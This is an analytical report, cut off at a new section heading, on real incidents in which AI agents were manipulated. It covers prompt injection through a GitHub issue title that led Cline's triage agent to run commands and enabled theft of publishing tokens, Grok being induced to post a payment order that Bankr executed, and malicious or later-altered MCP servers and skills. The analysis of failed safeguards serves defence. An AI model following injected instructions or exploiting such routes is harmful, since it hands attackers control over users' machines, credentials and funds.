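Neither the Drift thefts nor the LiteLLM releases required anyone to deceive a model, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented them. The thieves who took Drift's tokens did not need to manipulate its chat agent, and ordinary programs stole the credentials in the Trivy campaign. Snyk reports that the first intruder at Trivy published an editor extension that tried to misuse AI coding agents on developers' computers, but none of the accounts of the LiteLLM attack say the extension played a part in it. By contrast, the theft of a publishing credential at Cline, which makes an AI coding agent, began with text that an agent read.

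## How text read by one agent changed a package used by others

Cline is an open-source AI coding agent. On 17 February 2026, someone used a genuine Cline access token to publish an unauthorized version of its command-line program that also installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on the user's computer. People and automated systems downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours it was available. The token leak most likely involved another agent, which Cline used to answer bug reports from the public.

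### The agent that answered bug reports

GitHub calls a bug report an issue, and anyone with an account can open one on a public project. On 21 December 2025, Cline set up an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude to read each new issue, whoever opened it, look into it and reply. The issue's title went straight into the agent's instructions. The agent could run commands, edit files and browse the web.

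The agent could read Cline's code on GitHub but not change it, and it had no publishing credentials. But it ran in GitHub's build service, which keeps files from earlier jobs so that later ones finish faster. Any job on a project's main branch can read and write these stored files, even if it doesn't need them. Cline's nightly job, which published test versions, loaded some of these files and held publishing tokens. Anyone who could get the agent to run a program could therefore tamper with the stored files and wait for the nightly job to use them.

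The nightly job would then have been a confused deputy. A review of only the agent's GitHub permissions would have found little to worry about, because the two jobs were connected through shared storage.

The nightly job's tokens could also publish ordinary releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two catalogues of editor extensions, tie a token to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and ordinary extensions. The npm registry can limit a token to one package, but Cline released its nightly and ordinary versions under the same package name.

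### What Adnan Khan tested

Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness in late December. In *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), he describes copying the project and opening issues in the copy with instructions to the agent in their titles. The agent ran his chosen program in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made.

Khan reports reproducing only this first step. He based his account of the route from the agent to the publishing tokens on Cline's public build settings and his earlier research, in which he had tampered with stored build files at other projects. After the February release, he added a statement that he had not conducted overt tests on Cline's own project. The statement appears in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

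### Five weeks without an answer

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed the company again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Cline also stopped its publishing jobs from loading stored files and began replacing its credentials.

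According to Cline's post-mortem, quoted at length in *Postmortem* (skybrian, 2026), Cline then replaced the two tokens for its editor extensions, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked npm's page of tokens for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one.

Cline had a second chance to catch the mistake. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working Cline tokens for npm and OpenVSX. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old publishing token. It had also checked all releases since 21 December and found no unauthorised ones. That audit could show whether a thief had already used a token, but Cline needed to test the old token itself to find out whether it still worked.

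The altered version, 2.3.0, appeared on npm at 11:26 UTC on 17 February. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security firm StepSecurity flagged it 14 minutes later. But Cline did not publish a clean version until 19:23, according to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). At 19:30 it marked 2.3.0 as deprecated, which warns users but leaves the file available for download. Cline also revoked the correct token that day and told Khan he had been right to doubt the first replacement.

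### How the token probably leaked

The post-mortem establishes that the agent was open to manipulation and that somebody published version 2.3.0 with the token Cline had failed to revoke. It describes how an attacker could have stolen the token, but the case that somebody did rests on other evidence.

For *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) searched an archive of public GitHub activity and found that an account had opened an issue on Cline's real project at 03:51 UTC on 28 January. The issue's title contained an instruction to the agent. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and retitled it "user error". This was 12 days before Khan published, but the wording followed his tests. Khan had reported the flaw privately, but his test copy was public, so anyone could have read the issues he opened there on 2 January.

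Khan had been watching Cline's build records for signs of an attack. Between 31 January and 3 February, he saw the nightly job fail in an unusual way that can result from tampering with stored files. Together with the issue of 28 January and the email of 10 February, this makes theft through the agent by far the most likely explanation.

It is less clear who published the altered version. Khan says the January account was not his. mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a log of Bargury's investigation, supports this, because the account and Khan collected their test results at different internet addresses. Bargury attributes both the January attempt and the February release to the account with "high confidence". He thinks its owner was hunting for bugs, because the account had tried a different attack the day before on a test project of the software company New Relic. But most of this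 evidence concerns January. The release came 20 days after the issue, and whoever took the token could have passed it to someone else.

### Where the chain could have broken

An attack along this route had to cross five boundaries.

| Boundary | Why it failed | What would have held |
|---|---|---|
| Between public text and the agent's instructions | Anyone could start the agent and put text in its instructions | Start it only for trusted contributors |
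| Between reading a report and running a program | The agent could run commands | Let it only read files and handle issues |
| Between the bug-report job and the release job | Both used the same stored files | Build releases without stored files |
| Between test releases and ordinary ones | The same tokens could publish both | Use a separate package and publisher for tests |
| Between a stolen token and a working one | Cline deleted the wrong npm token | Confirm that the old token no longer works |

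The best single change would have been to stop the agent from running commands or editing files. Khan recommends this, as does Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), and an agent that sorts bug reports can do its job without those abilities. A stranger might still have tricked it into posting a foolish reply, but not into running a program. Khan tested Claude Opus 4.5, and a newer model might have ignored his instructions, but removing the tools would have meant Cline didn't have to rely on the model to refuse every time.

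Limiting who could start the agent would also have kept strangers out, but the agent was there mostly to answer strangers' reports. Snyk advises against putting issue titles directly into an agent's prompt. Following this advice would have helped less, because the agent would still have had to read the report, where an attacker could have put the instruction.

Building releases without stored files would have taken a few minutes longer, by Khan's estimate, but it would have protected the tokens from anyone who got into the bug-report job another way. Separate tokens for test versions would have reduced the damage but not prevented it, because a thief could still have published an altered test version to its users.

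Revoking the stolen token was the most direct remedy. Cline required a maintainer to approve production releases, but only in its build system, and the person with the token could upload to npm directly. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that Cline had already set up trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a project's build system using a new, short-lived credential each time. Cline had apparently not turned off the older kind of token. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* says that Cline was not yet using trusted publishing, but the package records that Plate and Likhith reproduce show that it was. If Cline had turned off the older kind of token, the stolen one would have been useless for publishing, even though nobody had revoked it.

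### Other projects with similar agents

Cline was far from alone in giving an agent this kind of job. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 13,392 automated jobs that use agents, in 10,792 GitHub projects. Its detection program reported 519 possible weaknesses that would let outsiders' text steer an agent or a later script, and the researchers confirmed that an attacker could exploit 496 of them under the conditions they assumed. Even if each was in a different job, they would affect fewer than 4% of the jobs:

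496 / 13,392 = 3.7%

The true share could be higher. The program raised few false alarms, but that does not reveal how many weaknesses it missed.

Not all of these weaknesses would lead to a release, either. *GitInject* (2026) notes that agents in build systems can often run commands and use their job's access token, and that some can start other jobs. The harm from a successful injection therefore depends partly on what those jobs are allowed to do, as it did at Cline.

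### Harmless software and 4,000 downloads

The grith article's headline, which the news site LWN repeated, turns about 4,000 downloads into 4,000 compromised machines. As with LiteLLM, downloads are a poor guide to the number of machines affected. Plate gives a total of 418,545 downloads for the 30 days to 17 February, which works out for an average eight hours as

418,545 / 30 × 8 / 24 ≈ 4,650

The 4,000 downloads are thus close to Cline's normal traffic, which probably includes many downloads by automated systems. Some machines did install OpenClaw. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in installations that day but gave no number.

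OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent that can run commands and read files on its owner's computer. Likhith warned that its background service would give an attacker a lasting foothold. Plate found that the altered Cline package neither installed nor started that service, and he thought the incident looked more like a prank than a serious attack. A commenter on LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) added that OpenClaw does nothing until somebody connects it to a model. Plate's assessment fits the contents of the package better, since the only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw. Cline said it found no evidence that users' data had been exposed.

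People agreed on these facts but disagreed about how serious the incident was. The official advisory rates its severity as low, while a second entry in the same database, OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), lists the release as malicious code. Bargury objected that the severity was "as high as it gets". The low rating makes sense as a measure of the damage, which was mostly unwanted software that people had to remove. Bargury was judging the control gained by the attacker, who could have installed a password-stealing program on the same machines instead of OpenClaw.

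The possible harm also shrank over time. Snyk points to the more than five million installations of Cline's editor extension, many of which update automatically. That figure is a reasonable measure of the danger before 9 February, because until then a thief may have held the tokens for the extension as well. By 17 February Cline had replaced those tokens, and the one token it had missed could publish only the command-line package. An attacker with worse intentions could that day have reached the machines that made roughly 4,000 downloads, and any other systems whose credentials were stored on them.

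The DeFi losses can be added up in dollars because the thieves took assets with a market price. A dollar total for the Cline attack would be close to zero, about the same as for an attack that failed at the first step. A record that allowed comparison with other attacks on agents would need to include both the damage done and the number of machines on which the attacker could run programs.

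## When one agent's words moved another agent's money

On 4 May 2026, Bankr, an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency, sent about 3 billion tokens to an attacker from a wallet it had set up for Grok, xAI's chatbot. The attacker had no password or private key for the wallet, but got Grok to post text on the social network X that read as a payment order, and Bankr carried it out. The tokens were reportedly worth between $150,000 and $200,000.

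### How Grok came to have a wallet

Bankr takes orders in ordinary language, including from public posts on X. It creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with it and treats posts from that account as orders from the wallet's owner. This makes buying easy. For example, Manifold, a platform where artists sell digital works, tells artists to tag Bankr in a post so that followers can buy the work by replying.

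Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, recounts that on 7 March 2025 an X user asked Grok to name a token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user had Bankr create it. Trading fees for the token's creator then went to Grok's wallet. Later that day, a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ether of these fees. Bankr's co-founder, who goes by Deployer, announced that Bankr would stop responding to Grok. The wallet soon collected more than $600,000 in further fees.

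Bankr therefore knew of the weakness almost 14 months before the larger theft. Outsiders had less reason to notice it. The OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, treated the episode as background because the news article it assessed reported no harm.

According to Deployer's explanation in CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, an earlier version of Bankr ignored Grok's replies to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another, but the developers left this rule out when they rewrote the agent.

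### From a post to a payment

According to CryptoSlate's reconstruction, Grok's wallet already held a membership token for Bankr Club, Bankr's paid tier, when the attacker posted disguised text on X. Grok publicly replied with a plain-English version that tagged Bankr and asked it to send the DRB tokens. Bankr then sent them to the attacker's address.

BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* says the attacker had sent Grok's wallet the membership token as a gift. It also reports that the attacker quickly moved the DRB to another wallet and sold it, and that their X profile disappeared within minutes.

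### Identity and intent

Bankr could confirm that the order came from Grok's account, but it was wrong to infer that the account's owner wanted the payment. That inference is reasonable for most accounts, because only the owner or someone who has broken in can post. Grok's account, however, replies to members of the public, so strangers partly decide what it posts, and a post may show only that somebody asked for those words.

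Stronger proof of identity would not have stopped Bankr from acting as a confused deputy. If xAI had signed every post from Grok with a private key, the signature on this one would have been genuine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in a chain of agents that handles invoices. The service at the end can check the credential it receives, but it cannot detect that text in an email led an earlier agent to exceed the user's permission.

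*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that each step in such a chain carry cryptographic proof that its authority comes from a person's permission. By that rule, Bankr should have refused every payment order from Grok, not just the attacker's. Deployer said nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so apparently nobody could have given permission for the orders.

Bankr could have asked for confirmation before paying, but a request sent to Grok's account on X would have gone to the same chatbot, and the attacker could have tried to make it say yes. CryptoSlate recommends that the agent only draft a payment and that the owner approve it in a separate wallet.

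An owner can also state in advance which payments are acceptable. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) suggests comparing the recipient and amount of each payment with a mandate registered earlier. The result does not depend on whether or how somebody persuaded the agent. The paper applies this check to Lobstar Wilde, an agent that sent a stranger its entire holding of about 52 million tokens after a request for roughly $320. The agent's operator put the loss at about $450,000, and reports described the transfer as an error.

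A mandate only approximates what the owner wants, so it can block an unusual payment the owner intended or allow a theft that stays within its limits. Somebody also has to write the mandate, and Grok's wallet had no administrator to do so.

### The gifted membership

Several reports say the membership token expanded what the wallet could do. BeInCrypto writes that it activated the agent's full ability to make transfers. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* cites an X user who said the token unlocked all of Bankr's tools. CryptoSlate also found in its own review that the token widened the wallet's transfer privileges, but does not treat this as the whole explanation.

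Bankr's documentation, however, says that Club membership raises the daily message limit from 100 to 1,000, which has nothing to do with transfers. According to a copy of Bankr's instructions published by HivemindOS, people need either a Club subscription or paid credits to use Bankr at all. If that rule applied to Grok in May 2026, the gift may only have given Grok access to Bankr. But the instructions are undated, and the rules may have changed more than once. A user extracted ether from Grok's wallet in March 2025, before Bankr Club existed.

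If the token did widen the wallet's permissions, Bankr had made a separate mistake. Anyone can normally send a token to a public blockchain address without the owner's consent. A service that grants powers to whoever holds a certain token therefore lets strangers change what someone else's wallet can do. Bankr could have prevented this by asking the owner to accept the membership before it took effect.

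### The public record and the deleted post

The transfer took place on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum. Its public record shows 3 billion DRB moving from Grok's wallet to another address, and Bankr also reported the payment at the time. The amount, the sending wallet and the receiving address are therefore in little doubt.

The record does not include posts on X, so it cannot show what anyone asked Grok to do. Nor can it show how Bankr's software interpreted the membership token. It counts tokens rather than dollars, which helps explain why reports of the loss differ. John's figure of $174,000 implies a price of about $0.000058 per token:

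174,000 / 3,000,000,000 = 0.000058

A seller of so many tokens would probably have pushed the price down and received less than that.

The attacker's post has been deleted. John says that nobody saved the exact text, and CryptoSlate could not examine it. Published descriptions of the disguise rely on what other people wrote about it on X. Bankr confirmed that prompt injection had led Grok to issue the order. Bankr was well placed to know what its own agent had received, but it also had an interest in saying that Grok was the one manipulated. Grok's account also described the incident as a prompt injection, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot can produce such an explanation from other people's posts.

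The accounts also differ on what the attacker asked Grok to do. BeInCrypto says the message told Grok to authorize a large transaction. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, which marks most of its summary as reported or alleged, the attacker asked Grok to translate a message and relay it to Bankr. If so, Grok did what its user asked, and the text became an injected instruction only when Bankr read it.

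### What came back

Deployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. The remaining 20% was worth $30,000 to $40,000 at the reported values. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some DRB as an informal "bug bounty", a reward for finding a flaw.

A group called the DRB Task Force rejected that description and called the incident theft. It said the attacker had offered to return 80% only after the community obtained his personal details. If so, most of the money came back because the attacker failed to hide his identity. An attacker who stayed anonymous could have kept everything, since neither Bankr nor xAI could reverse the transfer.

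### Fourteen more wallets

Bankr announced another breach on 19 May, 15 days after the theft from Grok's wallet. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that the company halted transactions after hearing of compromised wallets, then found that an attacker had accessed 14. The shutdown covered swaps, transfers and token creation, according to MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). Bankr promised to reimburse all losses, told everyone not to sign transactions for now, and told affected users to abandon their accounts.

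Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* estimates the total loss at about $150,000. Bankr's announcement gave no figure. This matches the lowest estimate for the Grok theft, but the two losses are separate.

Bankr did not explain in its announcement how the attacker got in, but it promised updates. Yellow calls the breach an "AI attack" and blames the wallets that Bankr creates for X accounts. MetaTrader's article cites an outside commentator, Xian, who thought prompt injection was part of the method. None of these sources includes a post-mortem from Bankr that confirms either explanation.

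Yellow reports that Bankr urged victims to abandon their wallets at once because the attacker might have their seed phrases, the lists of words from which anyone can recreate a wallet's private keys. A thief with a seed phrase can move the money without persuading an agent or going through Bankr. The warning may have been only a precaution, but if the attacker did have the phrases, stopping Bankr's transactions could not have protected those 14 wallets. It could still have protected other users if the attacker was sending orders through Bankr.

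It is also unclear who held the keys. After the Grok theft, Bankr said it did not hold the keys to Grok's wallet, but according to Base's documentation, Bankr manages the private keys in the wallet service it offers to agents. Both could be true if Grok's wallet was set up differently from that service, or if another company stores the keys on Bankr's behalf. Peaster describes Grok's wallet as running on technology from the wallet company Privy. Without an explanation of these arrangements, outsiders cannot tell whose systems an attacker would have had to enter to steal the keys.

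### What Bankr changed

After the Grok theft, Bankr put a stronger block on Grok's account. This should prevent another theft through Grok, but it does not cover other accounts where a chatbot answers strangers. Unless Bankr tests for the new block, a developer could also drop it in a later rewrite, as happened to the old one.

Bankr also pointed users to a setting that stops it from acting on replies on X, and to restrictions on API keys, which other programs use to send it orders. BeInCrypto presents these controls as new, while CryptoSlate says they already existed. The setting for X replies would have stopped the DRB payment if somebody had switched it on for Grok's wallet, but the restrictions on API keys would not have, because the order came from a public post.

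Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* now lists controls that cover a whole wallet, including a default spending limit of $500 a day, far below the value of the DRB transfer. Bankr's developer documentation says that these controls apply to orders from chat and from other programs, and that an API key cannot change them. Neither page is dated, so Bankr may have planned the limits before either theft. The controls work only on transactions that pass through Bankr, so they would not stop a thief who has the wallet's seed phrase.

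### Who was responsible

Both agents mostly worked as designed. If the reports of the deleted post are right, Grok turned disguised text into plain English, as a user had asked. Bankr then sent the amount and used the address that the order specified. The clearest malfunction was the missing block on Grok, and a test that replayed the March 2025 theft would probably have exposed it.

The attacker was responsible for the theft, but both developers could have made it harder. xAI could have checked Grok's replies for payment orders before posting them, as CryptoSlate recommends. The wallet was public, and a user had already taken some of its funds in 2025, so the danger was foreseeable. But xAI could not know every program that might read Grok's posts as commands, or what wording each would accept.

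Bankr had created the link between Grok's posts and the money, had seen somebody exploit it, and had once blocked it. It could also have refused the payment without any help from xAI. Even if Bankr never held the keys, it therefore bears more of the responsibility than xAI.

The AI Incident Database lists both companies as alleged developers of the systems involved. It lists DRB holders among those harmed, but not xAI, which reflects uncertainty about whose money this was. Bankr said the wallet belonged to whoever controlled Grok's X account, but Deployer left it to the DRB community to decide what to do about the missing 20%. An ordinary owner could have moved the fees elsewhere or turned off payments made by public reply, but according to Bankr, nobody at xAI was responsible for doing so.

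## Tools and skills that changed after they were approved

Bankr paid on an order that nobody in charge of Grok's wallet had approved. Users do approve most of the tools and skills their agents use, but usually only once, at installation. The maker can often change a tool later, and the agent keeps using it with the same permissions.

### The unofficial Postmark server

Postmark sends email for other companies' software. It had published its official MCP server on GitHub but not on npm, the JavaScript registry. On 15 September 2025 a developer uploaded a copy to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. The Hacker News (2025) reports that version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address.

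Users saw no difference, because their emails still arrived and the tool still reported success to the agent. A reviewer who had approved the code a day earlier would have been right about that version. The security firm Koi, which found the change, calls the tool the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

The dates in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* show that all the harmless versions of the package appeared within about two days, too short a time for users to have learned much about it. Koi nevertheless describes a tool that worked so well for 15 versions that developers came to depend on it, and Postmark also writes that the attacker built trust over those versions. Many users probably trusted the package because it had Postmark's name, though Postmark says it had nothing to do with it.

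Koi estimated that the package copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but acknowledged that this was a guess. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, then assumed that 20% of them led to active use by an organisation and that each of those 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The true figure could be far lower, because the package had only 1,643 downloads in total, some of them of the harmless versions, and downloads are no better a guide to the number of users here than they were for LiteLLM.

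The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm by 25 September. This prevented new installations, but copies already installed continued to forward email until someone removed them.

The postmark-mcp update at least had a new version number. Many MCP servers run on their operator's computers instead of the user's. Red Hat (2026) points out that the operator can change what such a server returns without a new version, a review or an automated test. A user who approves the server's address is therefore trusting whatever the operator runs there later.

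### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A skill can be listed in a registry without anyone having approved it. OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline package installed, has an official registry called ClawHub. In late January 2026, attackers began publishing skills there disguised as useful tools, many of them for trading cryptocurrency. Users who followed the instructions that came with these skills installed programs that steal passwords.

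These skills were apparently malicious from the day they appeared, unlike postmark-mcp. Users who assumed they were safe because the official registry listed them were relying on a check that either didn't happen or didn't work.

Several groups counted the malicious skills. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, summarised researchers' findings in *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). The malware database OpenSourceMalware published its own count. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, cites a third figure, from the security firm Bitdefender.

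| Source | Period in 2026 | Count | What it counted as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThaiCERT | 27 January to 1 February | Over 230 skills | Skills on ClawHub and GitHub that impersonated legitimate tools to spread password-stealing malware |
| OpenSourceMalware | 31 January to 2 February | 386 skills, after 28 from 27 to 29 January | Fake cryptocurrency trading tools that delivered information-stealing malware and shared the same control servers |
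| Bitdefender | OpenClaw's first few weeks | About 17% of the skills it analysed | Skills that carried a malicious payload |

The first two counts cover similar skills over overlapping periods, so they probably include many of the same ones. OpenSourceMalware's definition is the narrowest. The skills it counted shared control servers, so its figure measures the size of one campaign and would exclude an unrelated thief's skills.

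Bitdefender's definition covers any malicious payload, but its 17% figure applies only to the skills it analysed. If it analysed suspicious skills first, the share for the whole registry would be lower. The figure is also not the chance that a user would install a malicious skill, which depends on which skills people choose.

Unit 42 points out that an installed skill could already use the agent's files, stored passwords and logged-in accounts, so attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in OpenClaw.

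### A harmless skill with a changeable source

In June 2026 the security firm AIR showed that a skill's behaviour can change even if its files do not. AIR published a skill called brand-landingpage in a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement (The Hacker News, 2026). Every skill scanner that AIR tried marked it as safe, including scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA (Constantin, 2026).

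The skill contained no malicious code, but it sent agents to a web address whose contents AIR could rewrite after the review. AIR used this ability only to collect users' email addresses. The scanners' results were correct for the files they examined, but it was a mistake to assume that those files determined everything the skill would do.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. In a later post, *Plugin4Shell*, the company says it "seized control" of those agents, which is a strong phrase given that it only collected email addresses. AIR could presumably have sent harmful instructions instead, but it is unclear how many agents would have followed them. AIR sells products that vet add-ons for agents, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the weakness would be just as real if the skill had reached only a few hundred agents.

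The same post describes 925 skills that were hijacked when already in use, through takeovers of their code repositories. According to AIR, 134,000 agents were affected. Even a careful check of the maintainer would have gone out of date, because the person users had decided to trust no longer controlled the skill.

### The cloned Paperclip skills

An attacker used the same weakness to steal credentials in July 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to a GitHub account that published a full copy of the repository for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a very similar name. The copy included Paperclip's skills, which appeared on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, on 5 July.

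At first the skills were unchanged copies of the real ones. On 11 July the attacker added instructions that led agents to download and run a program that stole credentials. The skills kept their names, their place in the registry and the install counts they had built up while clean. That day they ranked eighth on the registry's list of trending skills.

Zenity noticed the skills and repositories late on 1 August. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, about three weeks after the malicious change.

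The same attacker had much less success on PyPI, the Python registry, where outsiders spotted one malicious package in under two hours and another within an hour. More people may be watching PyPI's packages. The PyPI packages also contained the program that did the stealing, while the skills contained only written instructions for fetching it.

By 2 August the skills had more than 1.7 million installs between them. Zenity warns that this is not a count of people. The registry counts each installation, and the total adds up the figures for related skills. The trending list in July showed six of them. If most users installed all six together, the number of times somebody installed the set was closer to

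1,700,000 / 6 ≈ 283,000

That fits Zenity's observation that several of the skills each showed nearly 300,000 installs. Even this smaller number can include repeat installs by the same user or automated system.

The 1.7 million figure measures how popular the skills looked on the registry, which matters because popularity helps users decide what to install. It does not count thefts. Some of the installs date from before 11 July, while the skills were still clean. After that date, the main set of harmful instructions applied only when an agent had to install or start Paperclip. Zenity says it does not know how many victims there were.

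Zenity (2026) announced the campaign, along with other findings, on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference. Zenity had identified dozens of malicious skills in public registries. One was installed more than 250,000 times over several months and became one of its registry's 150 most popular skills.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity sells security for agents and used the announcement to promote a free tool, which runs a skill in an isolated environment and records what the agent does. The tool could have exposed the Paperclip skills from 11 July onwards, but a test on 5 July would have found nothing wrong with them.

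After the skills were removed from the registry, anyone who had installed them still had to delete them by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

### Plugin4Shell

Version pinning is the usual defense against changes like these. A plugin for a coding agent can bundle skills, programs and settings for MCP servers. A marketplace that uses pinning reviews one exact state of the plugin's code and records its commit hash, a 40-character identifier for that state. The agent should then install only that code, whatever the plugin's owner does later.

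On 17 September 2026 AIR disclosed that four major coding agents requested the plugin version recorded by the marketplace but did not check that they had received it. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the owner of a plugin's repository could therefore substitute malicious code. The marketplace's record would still have shown the approved version.

*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) adds that the attack needed no action from the user if automatic updates were on. The attacker did need control of the plugin's repository, either as its owner or by obtaining the owner's access. Users who had installed only reviewed plugins from a marketplace they trusted were still exposed.

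Sakis lists the state of the fixes as of 21 September. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) gives the same version numbers for Claude Code and Codex as of 6 October.

| Product | Developer | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI | Version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub | None by 21 September 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Google | None to come, as the product is discontinued |

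AIR argues that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem, because only the agent, which fetches the code, can compare it with the record. A marketplace can restrict plugins to those from code-hosting services that block some forms of the attack, but AIR says this gives Gemini CLI no protection.

In the Trivy attack, projects that had pinned the scanner's add-on by its fingerprint were safe. Plugin4Shell is consistent with this, because a fingerprint identifies code reliably but protects a project only if a program compares it with the code that arrives. Trent (2026) concludes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that companies should treat coding agents as untrusted code that an attacker may be able to steer.

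AIR's larger claims deserve some skepticism. The millions of affected agents in its headline are those that had the flaw, not those that were attacked. AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, but the flaw at the hosting company Smithery had come to light almost a year earlier.

### One credential for 3,000 servers

Smithery runs a registry of MCP servers and hosts many of them so users do not have to run them themselves. In June 2025, researchers at the security firm GitGuardian found that a configuration flaw let them read private files on the machine where Smithery prepared servers for hosting. One file held a credential for the cloud service that ran the servers.

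Smithery needed that credential only to store packaged copies of the servers, but it also gave control over the running servers, because the cloud service used one type of credential for both purposes and Smithery had not limited this one. The account contained 3,243 applications, mostly hosted MCP servers but also some parts of Smithery's own systems.

An attacker with the credential could have run programs on any of these servers and collected the passwords and keys that customers' agents sent to them. GitGuardian confirmed that requests to one server could contain a customer's key. The attacker could also have changed what the servers returned to inject instructions into the agents that used them.

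GitGuardian found the flaw on 10 June and reported it on 13 June. Smithery replaced the exposed credential the next day and completed the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, so SC Media's *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers* describes the servers as exposed to potential attack.

Anyone who approves a hosted server is also relying on the host. A customer could have read the server's public code, found it harmless and still been at risk, because an intruder could have altered the running copy without changing the published code.

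GitGuardian adds that most of the servers used long-lived keys, though the protocol's guidance recommends more limited permissions. These keys, like the credentials stolen in the Trivy campaign, can work until their owners replace them.

### Anthropic and OX Security

Developers of MCP software also share code, since most build on official kits that Anthropic created rather than writing their own implementation of the protocol. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which argues that a design choice in those kits has made many products unsafe.

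The choice concerns servers that run on the same machine as the application using them. The application starts such a server by running a command from its settings, and the kits run whatever command they receive. That causes no trouble when the settings come from the machine's owner, but OX found applications that let other people influence the settings and so run programs of their choice on the machine.

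OX ran commands on six live services and sent developers more than 30 reports. It lists ten affected products and marks three, including LiteLLM, as patched. Nine of 11 MCP registries accepted a test entry from OX, so most of them offered little assurance about what they listed.

OX's estimates of more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations are less well supported. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* gives figures that suggest where the download total comes from: 73 million for Anthropic's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, another library.

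73 + 57 + 22 = 152 million

LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the kit, so a single installation may be counted twice. OX had confirmed 7,374 of the 200,000 installations, or under 4%. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite considers the report worth reading but thinks its headline suggests a broader flaw than OX had found.

OX first contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "expected" and declined to change the protocol. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes Anthropic's reasoning that an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain, whose software also passes on such commands, gave OX a similar answer. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers, but maintained that developers were responsible for securing their own code.

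By then, OpenAI and Google had also adopted MCP, and Anthropic had donated it to a body within the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

Anthropic's argument is strong for a person who adds a server to their own computer. Running a local server means running a program, and the kit cannot distinguish programs the owner wants from those they don't. OX's findings partly support this. OX lists five coding tools as vulnerable, but an attack could succeed without any action by the user in only one of them, Windsurf.

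The argument is much weaker for a web service that accepts settings from its visitors, because the visitor who supplies the command is the attacker and the service's owner never sees a request for permission. Anthropic expects the service's developer to block such input. OX replies that tens of thousands of developers will not all discover the problem and solve it correctly. It has some evidence for this, since it got past protections that the makers of Flowise, a program for building agents, had added.

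OX wants the official kits to run only commands from an approved list, so that products built on them would gain the protection by updating. But Upsonic, one of the ten products OX names, already had such a list, and OX found a way around it. A list in the official kits would have to be stricter than Upsonic's, which could prevent people from running servers they wrote themselves.

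## Experiments on how errors spread between agents

In an experiment, researchers can plant one known error, run the same task many times and count how many agents repeat it, whereas investigators of a real incident work backwards from incomplete records. Most such experiments use small teams of agents that divide a task into parts, such as planning, programming and reviewing, and pass text to one another.

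### One false statement in six systems

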